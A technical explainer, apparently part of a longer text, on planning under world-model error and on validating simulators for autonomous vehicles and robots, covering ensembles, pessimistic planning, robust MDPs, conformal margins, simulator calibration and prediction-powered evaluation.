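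## Planning with a model that may be wrong

The simplest defence against a wrong model is to plan again after every action, as WebDreamer does, but replanning can't undo an action already taken. Other defences are meant to allow for the model's error before the system acts.

### Replanning from fresh observations

Replanning needs only a new observation, and it stops prediction errors from accumulating as the system acts. In the earlier example with a one-step error of 1 cm and L = 1.1, a car that carried out a 50-step plan without new observations could end up 11.6 metres from its predicted position. A car that replans at every step stays within 1 cm of its latest one-step prediction, apart from measurement error. But the planner still compares its options using 50-step forecasts, so it can pick the wrong one.

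Replanning also can't remove an error that recurs in every forecast. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 50 km/h, and its planner brakes as late as the model allows. With an assumed friction coefficient of 1.0, the car starts braking 9.8 metres away. If the road is wet and the true coefficient is 0.65, the planner will next observe that the car is slowing too little, but the tyres are already at their limit. The car hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h however often it replans. It could have avoided this by braking gently earlier and using the result to correct its friction estimate.

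*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) compared learned models in a planner that replans. A simulated robot crossed an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and its planner evaluated 50 candidate sequences of ten actions. The most accurate model had half the squared error of the least accurate, but their rewards were statistically equivalent and their collision rates were 12% and 14%. Replanning did not eliminate collisions. It may have hidden the effect of the difference in accuracy, but the experiment did not test that directly.

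### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. Where the data are plentiful, training pushes all the models towards the same answer. Elsewhere they are freer to differ, so developers treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance. If fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that model i predicts and f̄(s, a) is the average over N models, a common measure is

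disagreement(s, a) = √[(1/N) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²]

Suppose five models predict that a hard swerve will move the car sideways by 2.0, 2.9, 3.4, 4.1 and 5.1 metres. The average is 3.5 metres, and the disagreement, measured as the standard deviation, is about 1.05 metres. For gentle braking, which is common in the data, the disagreement might be a few centimetres.

Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share. If every recording comes from a dry road, all five models will predict the dry stopping distance even on a wet road, and they may agree to the centimetre. Models of the same type also tend to fill gaps in the data in the same way, as the separately trained models in the refugee example did.

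*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes a stronger criticism, that disagreement between models reflects the training procedure instead of ignorance. In its linear example, the data contain no information about one direction of the input. Training leaves the weights for that direction unchanged, so the models differ there only because of their random starting values. Developers choose the scale of those values, and if they choose a tenth of the scale that would represent the real uncertainty, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the correct value.

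*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured the problem in a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. If the spread were the right size, about 68% of true values would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. After 100 steps, only 4.6% did. One cause was that the program fed the ensemble's average prediction back to all five predictors at each step, which kept them from drifting apart as their errors grew. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised the figure to 33%. The predictors also shared most of their network, which limited how much their predictions could differ.

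The spread still ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. A planner could use it to tell which predictions are less reliable, but not to decide how much room to leave around an obstacle. Singh studied one robot, one gait and one dataset, and did not train a policy, so the effect on actual decisions is unknown.

Even the ranking can fail on unfamiliar actions. In one family of world models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. This is a serious weakness for planning because a planner that searches widely will consider many actions that no sensible policy has taken.

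### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimistic planning lowers the predicted value of actions whose results are uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied it to policies trained entirely on recorded data, where no new observation can correct the model. They replace the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts the error into lost reward. In the earlier table, the car swerved because its model scored swerving at −90 and braking at −100. A penalty of 60 points for the rarely recorded swerve and 5 for braking would change the scores to −150 and −105, so the car would brake. Like shrinkage, the penalty lowers uncertain estimates most.

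If u really is an upper limit and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value in the model never exceeds its true value. The policy that training produces, π̂, then satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λ ε_u(π) for every policy π

where V is true value and ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u over π's simulated runs. In other words, π̂ does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. That normally includes the policy that collected the data.

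In practice, nobody has such a u. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicted, acknowledged that this estimate had no guarantee, and tuned λ by hand. Across 12 datasets from simulated robots, the penalty raised the average score on 11, although some gains were small compared with the variation between runs. On the other dataset, which included expert runs of the one-legged Hopper, the penalty cut the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9.

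A pessimistic policy can still go beyond recorded behaviour. In another test, the data came from a simulated robot running, and the new task was to jump while running. The penalised policy scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. They call a state and action "known" if the probabilities of the next state are guaranteed to be within α of the truth. Any other action leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the simulated run stays for good:

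reward = −κ in HALT, and r(s, a) everywhere else

Setting κ to R_max, the largest possible size of a reward, makes entering an unknown region as bad as the worst possible future. If the distribution of starting states is known, the regret of the resulting policy is at most

planning error + 4γ R_max α/(1 − γ)² + [2R_max/(1 − γ)] × average of γ^T

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. The last term is the price of staying out of unknown regions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 27 points if the best policy takes its first unknown action after 200 steps, but 164 if it does so after 20. The whole range of possible values is only 200 points.

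Real systems cannot guarantee α either, so Kidambi and colleagues call an action unknown when the predictions of any two models in an ensemble differ by more than a chosen threshold. This safeguard made learning much steadier. Without it, policies for several simulated robots improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, which is consistent with exploiting errors in the model. On the Hopper dataset where MOPO scored 23.7, their method, MOReL, scored 108.7. MOReL could not make up for poor data, however, and its score for a four-legged robot fell from 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy to 1,001 with data from random actions.

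Wang found a case where penalising uncertainty increased collisions. The planner minimised the robot's distance from its goal plus a weighted risk term. With no risk term, the robot collided in 26% of runs. Using ensemble disagreement as the risk raised this to 34%, while using a small network trained on past collisions cut it to 14%, and using the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut it to 1%. Disagreement was highest where motion was hard to predict, and those places had little relation to where the obstacles were. The penalty therefore steered the robot towards places that were predictable but not always safe.

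The planner's basic score contained no cost for collisions, so disagreement had to serve as one. MOPO's penalty is instead meant to stop a planner from relying on rewards that may exist only in the model. The result therefore shows that a planner needs an explicit cost for harm as well as a penalty for uncertainty, but it doesn't refute pessimism. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and costs change abruptly.

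A policy that always avoids unknown actions produces no data on how well they work. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a check before deployment that certifies a world model only if no fixed action could beat the planner by more than a set margin, after allowing for the model's error. If no available model passes, developers collect more recordings of the actions that caused the failure.

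### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust planner starts with a set of plausible models and picks the action whose worst result across the set is best. Suppose a car can't tell whether the road is dry or wet, and its two models give these scores:

| Action | Dry-road model | Wet-road model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Brake and scrape the kerb | −70 | −70 | −70 |

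The robust choice is to scrape the kerb. But if the road has only a 10% chance of being wet, straight braking has an expected score of −10, which is 60 points better than scraping the kerb. Scraping the kerb has the better expected score only if the chance of a wet road is above 70%.

For a sequence of decisions, the planner solves the robust Bellman equation, which *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) traces to work by Iyengar in 2005:

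v(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state s′. At every step, the equation evaluates each action under the worst member of its set, and the policy takes the action with the best result. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if the set of models has a 95% chance of containing the true one, the policy has at least a 95% chance of doing as well in reality as its calculated worst case.

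The equation is easy to solve because it takes the worst case separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Without such an assumption, calculating the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. But separate worst cases can contradict each other, for example by assuming a slippery road for braking and a dry one for steering. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* adds that the assumption rules out learning from experience when uncertainty in different states has a common source.

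An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. It amounts to a machine with two buttons, one of which always pays 1 point and the other nothing. One model says that the left button pays, and the other says the right. The player presses a button every second step, and the reward arrives one step later. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed expected totals are:

| Strategy | Guaranteed total |
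|---|---|
| Either button, with a separate worst case for each | 0 |
| Press a random button every time | 2.37 |
| Press a random button once, then use the one that pays | 4.29 |
| Know from the start which button pays | 4.74 |

A planner that takes the worst case for each button separately allows for both buttons giving no reward, although that happens in neither model. A planner that considers each model as a whole can identify the true one after a single press, and it gets most of the possible reward. A car that tests its brakes gently before it needs them does something similar.

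### Putting a region around a forecast

Conformal prediction turns a forecasting model's past errors into a safety margin. It needs a forecasting model, which can be a bad one, and some recordings that developers did not use to train it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the usual procedure. For each recorded pedestrian, the score is the largest distance at any moment between her predicted position ŷₜ and her true position yₜ:

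score = maxₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

To cover a share 1 − α of future pedestrians, developers sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

That score is the margin r. The planner then keeps the car at least its normal clearance plus r away from each predicted position.

Suppose developers have 19 recordings and want 90% coverage. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so r is the 18th smallest score, say 0.8 metres. A new pedestrian's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18. This doesn't depend on how people walk or how good the forecasts are. With only eight recordings, k would be nine, and the method could not produce a finite margin.

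The 90% is an average over all pedestrians. If one in 20 runs into the road, the region could exclude every runner and still meet the 90% target.

Higher coverage can also stop the car. Suppose the normal clearance from a person standing at the kerb is 1 metre. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide can leave a gap of at most 1.7 metres. At 90% coverage it needs a gap of 1.8 metres, so it can't pass without leaving its lane. If the 16th smallest score is 0.5 metres, 80% coverage requires a gap of only 1.5 metres, and the car can pass.

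The guarantee requires new pedestrians to behave like those in the recordings. This may no longer be true once the car uses the margin, because a wider margin changes how the car drives, and people react to how it drives. Binny (2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, because the planner's own caution causes it.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, using a forecast that ignored this reaction. They added a margin around the forecast to form a region that was meant to contain the pedestrian 90% of the time. When they calculated the margin once, from pedestrians who were not reacting to the car, this coverage fell to nearly zero. When they recalculated the margin after every change of plan, coverage was also near zero at first and recovered only when the margin stabilized. A pedestrian outside the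 region was not necessarily in danger, since she was moving away from the car, but the 90% guarantee had failed.

Their solution adds an allowance for the next change of plan:

new margin = margin measured under the current plan + β × change in the car's commands

where β limits how far a change in the car's commands can shift the pedestrian's path. The new margin depends on the new plan, which depends on the margin, so the program searches for a margin that satisfies both. Coverage stayed at the target while the margin shrank from a cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres. The method needs a reliable β and a starting margin that is already safe. The test also used 1,000 runs for each plan, which would be a lot of encounters with real pedestrians.

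Other methods offer weaker guarantees. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one adaptive method guarantees only the long-run average rate of misses, so it could have no misses for nine days and then miss in every case on the tenth. *When Environments Shift* (2026) extends the guarantee to surroundings that differ from the training data for reasons other than the car's behaviour.

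### Stopping, handing over and the cost of caution

Each of these methods can leave a planner with no acceptable action, so the system also needs something to do when planning fails. One option is a safety filter, which makes the smallest change to the planner's action that keeps the system safe. In a second simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used one on a small drone flying among five others. If h is the distance to another drone's predicted position, minus the collision distance and the conformal margin, the filter requires

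h after the action ≥ (1 − c) × h before it

If c = 0.2 and the drone has 10 metres to spare, it must still have at least 8 metres to spare after the next step. It can therefore approach another drone, but only more and more slowly.

If no action passes the filter, or the planner runs out of time, a simpler controller can take over. It might brake in a straight line or, like the backup in the moose-avoidance tests, steer away as fast as possible. Engineers can check such a controller more thoroughly than a learned planner because it does less.

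The trigger is harder to get right. A switch that responds to uncertainty would probably have stayed off in the Zoox case, because the wrong prediction was confident. Developers also can't rely on an ensemble's raw spread to set the threshold. They have to compare it with measured errors, and Singh found that rescaling the spread to match those errors corrected the one-standard-deviation range but not the two-standard-deviation range.

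Handing control to a person works only if the warning comes early enough. The Uber software predicted the collision about a second ahead, which is very little time for an inattentive operator to react. A web agent usually has much more time, because it can leave the page open while a person decides whether to approve an order.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a freeway becomes an obstacle. Even when caution causes no accident, it can waste time. In the drone simulation, the margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre and the drone's reward for progress rose from 1.6 to 2.68, with no collisions at any stage. The extra 7 metres had brought no measurable benefit, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. But in the corridor experiment with real robots, looking ahead slowed the crossing and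 greatly reduced the time spent too close to others.

Whether a fallback is worth having depends heavily on how often it acts unnecessarily. Suppose we deduct 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and 5 for an unnecessary hard stop, and one encounter in 100,000 would end in a collision without the fallback. If the fallback prevents that collision but also stops the car in one harmless encounter in 1,000, it causes about 100 unnecessary stops for each collision it prevents. The deductions for those stops add up to 500 points, so the fallback is worth having. If it stops the car in one harmless encounter in 300, they add up to about 1,670 points, which is more than the deduction for the collision.

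Uber tried to limit such stops with its one-second braking delay. Slowing gently at the first sign of trouble is often a better compromise. If a gentle slowdown carries a penalty of half a point instead of 5, the car can slow for ten times as many false alarms for the same total penalty. It also has more time to see what the pedestrian does before deciding whether to brake hard.

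## Testing a simulator against reality

How hard a car should brake depends partly on its stopping distance. Developers often get that distance from a simulator, so they need to know how wrong the simulator can be. Suppose developers want to test emergency-braking software on dry and wet asphalt at 30 to 60 km/h, using a simulator that calculates stopping distance from the car's speed and the road's friction.

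### Verification, validation and accreditation

DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024), the US Department of Defense's policy on simulations, defines three steps. Verification checks that a simulator matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that the simulator is acceptable for that use.

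To verify the braking simulator, engineers first run a case with a known answer. With a friction coefficient of 1.0 and brakes that respond instantly, a car at 50 km/h should stop in v²/(2μg), or 9.8 metres. If the simulator returns 12 metres, the code contains a mistake.

Engineers also have to estimate the error from approximation. A simple simulator moves the car forward in time steps of length h and holds its speed constant during each step. This overestimates the stopping distance by about v × h/2, where v is the speed when braking begins. At 14 metres per second, the error is about 0.7 metres for steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.07 metres for steps of 0.01 seconds. Because halving the step halves the error, engineers can estimate it without knowing the true stopping distance. If halving the step shortens the predicted distance by 0.35 metres, about 0.35 metres of error remains.

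NASA (2026), in its handbook for models and simulations, advises completing verification before comparing a simulator with reality. Otherwise engineers may mistake a coding error for a flaw in the physics model, or accept a simulator whose errors happen to cancel. If the braking simulator uses steps of 0.1 seconds and assumes 7% too much friction, its predicted braking distance will be almost exactly right from 50 km/h but wrong from other speeds.

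Validation applies only to a stated use because the use determines which errors matter. A half-metre error in predicted stopping distance is harmless when the simulator is used to compare two sets of tyres whose stopping distances differ by three metres, but dangerous in software that plans to stop half a metre from a pedestrian. A simulator that predicts stopping distances accurately may still predict swerves badly. The DoD instruction therefore requires a record of the intended use, the acceptance criteria and the exact version tested. If the tyre model changes, the simulator needs checking again.

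### Setting up the comparison

The developers start with the quantity the decision depends on. Here, that is how far the car travels from the brake command until it stops, including during any delay in the brakes.

Developers then decide how much simulator error they can accept. Suppose the software aims to stop two metres short of an obstacle, and the developers reserve one metre of that for simulator error. The simulator's average error must then be below one metre. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) warn in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* that accuracy requirements tend to change with budgets, schedules and the decision maker's attitude to risk. Setting the limit before the test stops developers from measuring an error of 1.3 metres and then choosing a limit of 1.5 metres so that the simulator passes.

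Next, a real car makes repeated stops on a test track, and the simulator receives the same speed, load and road conditions. The engineers should measure the road's friction with a separate instrument. If they calculated the friction from the car's stopping distances, the simulator would match those distances automatically.

The difference between a real and a simulated stop has several sources:

observed difference = model error + input error + numerical error + measurement error

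Validation is meant to find the model error, so the engineers need to know how large the other errors could be. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the numerical error is 0.07 metres. Satellite positioning might measure the distance to within 0.05 metres. Measuring friction could introduce a larger error. If the instrument reads 0.65 on a wet road but could be wrong by 0.02 either way, the simulated distance could be wrong by almost half a metre.

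### Comparing the averages

Suppose the simulated car stops in 15.1 metres on average from 50 km/h on the wet road, and ten real stops average 15.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. A 95% interval for the true difference is

(ȳ_real − ȳ_sim) ± t × √(s²_real/n + s²_sim/m)

where ȳ is an average, s a standard deviation, and n and m the numbers of real and simulated stops. The multiplier t depends on the amount of data. Simulated stops are cheap, so m can be large enough to make the last term negligible. With ten real stops, t is 2.26. With three, it is 4.30.

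| Real stops | Average difference | 95% interval | Error below 1 metre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 m | −1.0 to 2.0 m | Not shown |
| 10 | 0.5 m | 0.07 to 0.93 m | Yes |
| 10, allowing for the friction error | 0.5 m | −0.14 to 1.14 m | Not shown |

With three stops, the interval includes zero, so a standard significance test shows no significant difference between the simulator and reality. But the simulator could still be wrong by two metres. A developer who treated "no significant difference" as agreement could pass almost any simulator by running few or imprecise tests. It is safer to accept the simulator only if the whole interval lies within the limit. The simulator passes under this rule with ten stops and an exact friction reading, even though the difference is statistically significant.

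The last row allows for an error of up to 0.02 in the friction reading. More stops on the same road would not remove this error, because it affects every comparison in the same way. The engineers need a better friction measurement.

### Comparing the whole spread

Averages can agree when the simulator is still wrong about the bad cases. Here are five simulated and five real stops, in metres, from shortest to longest:

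| | Shortest | | | | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Real | 13.9 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 16.3 | 15.1 |

Software that starts braking 15.5 metres from an obstacle avoids it in all five simulated stops but hits it in two of the five real ones. A comparison that uses the whole distribution can detect the problem. Let F(x) be the share of stops shorter than x. The area between the two distributions is

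area = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx

For two samples of equal size, the area is the average gap between stops of the same rank. Here the gaps are 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, so the area is 0.52 metres.

The area between the simulated and measured cumulative distributions of stopping distance has the same units as the distance itself, so it is easy to compare with a limit. But it ignores direction, so a simulator that always stops half a metre too early scores the same as one that always stops half a metre too late. Small samples also produce some area by chance, even if the simulated and measured distances come from the same distribution. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend measuring the mismatch across the range of inputs, since a simulator may be accurate at 30 km/h and inaccurate at 60 km/h.

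Comparing only pass-or-fail results can hide a simulator's errors. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, compared simulated and real tests of emergency-braking software at Daimler Truck. In one test, a truck approached a stationary car at highway speed. The simulated run matched all five real runs on five yes-or-no criteria, including whether the truck avoided a collision and whether it braked fully. The team then deliberately added an error to the simulated sensor's distance readings. The simulated truck braked at a different point, but every yes-or-no result still matched, and only a comparison of the vehicles' paths revealed the error.

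Even without the added error, the simulated run was too different from two of the five real runs to count as equivalent. The real runs varied, so Reisgys and colleagues don't regard a match between one real and one simulated run as validation. They base their limits on the variation between real runs to check whether a simulated run could pass for another real one. But the limits get looser when the real runs vary more, whether or not the decision can tolerate the extra error.

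### Fitting a simulator that leaves something out

In the earlier example of brakes with a 0.2-second delay, engineers matched the real stopping distance from 50 km/h by lowering the simulator's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.78 instead of adding the delay. Repeating the test at that speed a thousand times would make them more certain of 0.78 without revealing the missing delay.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, address this by giving the simulator's error its own term:

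zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here zᵢ is the measured distance in test i, xᵢ is the speed, and η(xᵢ, θ) is the simulator's prediction with friction θ. The discrepancy δ(xᵢ) is the true distance minus the simulator's prediction at that speed, and εᵢ is measurement error. Nobody knows the shape of δ, so the method usually represents it as a Gaussian process, a flexible random curve that takes similar values at similar speeds. The program estimates θ and δ together.

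Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested a simulator with and without a discrepancy term, using an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that work is βx, where the true β is 0.65, but friction in the real machine reduces the output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports the estimates of β without a discrepancy term. With 11 observations, the estimate was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, it was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the extra data made the estimate look more certain even though the true value was more than six standard deviations away.

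Adding a general-purpose discrepancy term made the estimate of β much less certain, but the estimate still missed the true value. The data alone can't separate the parameter from the discrepancy. In the braking example, a friction of 1.0 plus a discrepancy of 2.8 metres gives the same stopping distance from 50 km/h as a friction of 0.78 with no discrepancy. Any friction value can match the stopping distances at every speed if the discrepancy is chosen to fit.

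Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only when they added realistic knowledge about the discrepancy, specifying that it was zero at zero effort and became more negative as effort rose. A brake engineer could similarly specify that a delay adds distance in proportion to speed, then use stops at several speeds to separate the effect of the delay from that of friction.

The discrepancy term is more useful for prediction than for finding true parameter values. Within the range of the data, predictions for the imaginary machine were accurate and improved with more observations. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) shows theoretically that the method's predictions can converge on reality even though its parameter estimates can be unreasonable.

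### Testing on the data used for fitting

A simulator with friction fitted to stops from 50 km/h will match those stops well even if its physics is wrong, so the match shows only that the fitting worked.

The usual precaution is to fit the simulator to some of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, point out that simulators nearly always need more tuning during testing. Once engineers have tuned the simulator to the test data, they need new data for a fair test.

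The choice of test data matters too. If engineers fit the simulator to half of the stops from 50 km/h and test it on the other half, they won't detect the missing brake delay. Testing it on stops from another speed would reveal the error.

### Beyond the tested conditions

Developers can't test a car's braking under every combination of conditions. Three speeds, three surfaces, three loads and three levels of tyre wear make 81 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 810 stops. Testing conditions separately can also miss what happens when they combine. For example, tests at 100 km/h on dry asphalt and at 50 km/h in standing water wouldn't show that the tyres may ride up on the water and lose most of their grip at 100 km/h.

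A correction that works at one setting can be wrong at another. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from PAVIN, a French facility that produces artificial rain. It produced about 19 mm/h when set to 17 mm/h, but only about 139 mm/h when set to 175 mm/h.

The discrepancy term doesn't solve this problem, because a general-purpose discrepancy curve returns to its average far from the data. That average is normally zero, so the prediction there comes from the fitted simulator alone. O'Hagan reports that the uncertainty range becomes wide in this region and may still be too narrow. Collecting more data inside the old range doesn't help.

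Testing the parts separately gives better grounds for extrapolation. Engineers could measure the brake delay on a bench and the tyres' friction on a rig, then predict the whole car's stopping distance without further fitting. If that prediction is right at 30, 45 and 60 km/h, they have some reason to trust it at 70. Oberkampf and colleagues argue that if two simulators match the data equally well, the one that needs fitting only to its parts has more predictive capability than the one that needs fitting to the complete system. Even so, tests of cool brakes can't show how much braking force the car loses when the brakes overheat.

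The parts of a simulator may also interact in ways nobody has checked. Freyer and Düser (2023), in *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods*, observe that different specialists now build the parts of a driving simulator and others assemble them. Although each specialist knows the range in which their own part is valid, someone still has to establish that range for the assembled simulator.

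The remaining option is to restrict the simulator's use. If it is accurate enough up to 60 km/h but not at 80, developers can accept it for tests up to 60. NASA's handbook recommends that simulators detect and report inputs outside their limits, so that a user who enters 80 km/h gets a warning along with the result.

### Can anyone validate a simulator?

Oreskes and colleagues object to calling a simulator of a natural system "verified". They argue that verifying something means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system whose components are all known to be correct. A simulator of a natural system is never closed, because its inputs are incomplete and the measurements rest on assumptions.

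Predictions that match observations don't prove that a simulator is correct, because an incorrect simulator can make the same predictions. At 50 km/h, the braking simulator with low friction and no delay matches reality just as well as one with the right friction and the right delay. Oreskes and colleagues prefer to say that observations confirm a simulator, and that confirmation is always a matter of degree.

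They were writing mainly about groundwater and nuclear waste, where the evidence was discouraging. They cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater predictions against what happened later, which found that none of the models had predicted accurately. Such failures typically occurred because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions changed unexpectedly.

Engineers reply that they don't claim their models are true. Oberkampf and colleagues say they care whether predictions improve decisions and are accurate enough for the purpose. The DoD definition likewise concerns the degree of accuracy for a specific use. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this answer and objected that the standard set for that purpose may not be the right one. For example, a simulator can meet a one-metre error limit when the limit should have been half a metre.

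The engineers' reply answers the logical objection, since saying that a simulator is accurate within a metre under stated conditions is a much weaker claim than saying it is true. Cancelling errors and changed conditions are still a problem, and can mislead engineers as easily as geologists. But engineers can test a car far more thoroughly than a waste repository. They can stop a car hundreds of times and see each result within seconds, while a repository has to contain its waste for thousands of years.

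Some of the researchers whom Oreskes and colleagues criticise argued that testing a simulator outside its intended use wastes resources and may lead developers to reject an adequate one. Oreskes and colleagues answer that varied tests give stronger support to the ideas behind a simulator. The braking example supports varied testing, because stops from 100 km/h would clearly expose the missing delay even if the software never had to brake from above 60 km/h. Developers can use such tests to look for faults without requiring a simulator to pass them before accepting it.

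### Grading the evidence

A decision maker who receives a simulated stopping distance may not know how thoroughly the simulation was checked. Oberkampf and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, designed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) to summarise this. The PCMM grades six elements from 0 to 3. The table applies the lowest and highest levels to the braking simulator.

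| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | A car reduced to a single moving point | The car as built, with every relevant part |
| Physics and materials | A curve fitted to old stopping distances | Physical models of tyres and brakes that need little fitting |
| Code verification | Hardly any tests of the software | Tests of all important algorithms against rigorous benchmark solutions |
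| Solution verification | Unknown error from time steps | Evidence that this error is small for every important output |
| Validation | Few or no comparisons with real stops | Measured accuracy for parts and the whole car in relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | One run with one friction value | A full analysis that separates chance from ignorance |

Level 3 also requires independent reviewers. A simulator can't get a high grade for validation without minimum grades for both kinds of verification.

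The grades measure how thoroughly people have checked a simulator, not how accurate it is. For example, if engineers start running the simulator with many friction values instead of one, their grade for uncertainty may rise from 0 to 1 even though the predictions are no more accurate. But the decision maker can now see how much the stopping distance might vary.

In one example, Oberkampf and colleagues give a project grades of 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. They advise against combining the grades because an average of 0.8 would hide the two zeros. They recommend reporting the lowest, average and highest grades together if managers insist on a summary. The grades also depend on judgement. Rider and Trucano, describing a later version, call the PCMM an expert elicitation tool.

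### Simulators for learned controllers

These procedures were developed mainly around engineered simulators, and learned controllers complicate them. A conventional braking program might always apply the brakes smoothly, so engineers can test the simulator with smooth braking. Training may instead produce a policy that pulses the brakes because this shortens the simulated stopping distance. Tests with smooth braking can't show whether pulsing also shortens the real distance, so engineers need to test the simulator with the policy's own actions. They also need to repeat some of these tests whenever training changes the policy substantially.

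A learned system may also react to details that a physical comparison treats as minor. Xia and colleagues therefore distinguish direct evaluation, which compares simulated conditions with real ones, from indirect evaluation, which compares how a system responds to each. For the braking software, engineers would check whether simulated spray resembles real spray (direct) and whether the software starts braking at the same distance in each (indirect). Indirect evaluation tests behavior closer to the system's decision, but its result may not apply to another version of the software.

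Engineers sometimes replace a slow, detailed simulator with a surrogate, a faster neural network trained to imitate it. NASA's 2026 handbook applies the same credibility and risk assessments to machine-learned surrogates used in critical decisions as to other simulators. It warns that a surrogate inherits the limitations of the original and adds its own. If a surrogate reproduces the braking simulator to within 5 centimetres, but the braking simulator is wrong by half a metre, the surrogate is still wrong by 45 to 55 centimetres. Only a comparison with real stops can reveal the half-metre error, and the top level of the ladder for world models requires such a comparison.

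## Combining simulated runs with a few real trials

Comparing a simulator with reality can show developers whether to accept it and how to correct its results. If they know its average error, they can subtract it, and even a biased simulator can then make their estimate of a policy's real-world performance more precise. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this called SureSim.

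### Correcting the simulated average

Suppose developers want to know how often a robot arm succeeds at picking up objects. For any one object and starting position, let Y be the real result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and f the simulated one. The real result always equals the simulated result plus the difference between them:

Y = f + (Y − f)

The same is true of averages, so the real success rate equals the average simulated result plus the average difference. Developers can estimate the first part from thousands of cheap simulated runs. For the second they need paired trials, in which the robot attempts the same task once in reality and once in simulation. With n paired trials and N further simulated runs,

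estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose that in 100 paired trials the robot succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, and that it succeeds in 78% of 10,000 further simulated runs. The estimated real success rate is 78 + (70 − 80) = 68%. This is lower than the 70% measured in reality because the simulated success rate was higher on the paired tasks than in the further runs, which suggests that the paired tasks were slightly easier than usual.

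The simulator's average error cancels, so a large bias does no harm if it is consistent. The simulator's usefulness depends on whether it succeeds and fails on the same tasks as the real robot. The table shows two simulators that both produce the averages above.

| | Both succeed | Only real run succeeds | Only simulated run succeeds | Both fail | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 68 | 2 | 12 | 18 | ±7.1 points |
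| Simulator B | 58 | 12 | 22 | 8 | ±11.3 points |
| Real trials alone | | | | | ±9.0 points |

The estimate is 68% with either simulator. Simulator A makes the estimate more precise than the real trials alone would, but Simulator B makes it less precise, because the differences between B's results and the real results vary more than the real results do.

SureSim applies a general statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a few trusted measurements to correct many easily produced predictions. For example, astronomers can use people's classifications of a few hundred galaxy images to correct a program's classifications of many thousands more.

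### Experiments with a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They took more than 2,000 additional simulated objects from an existing collection. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

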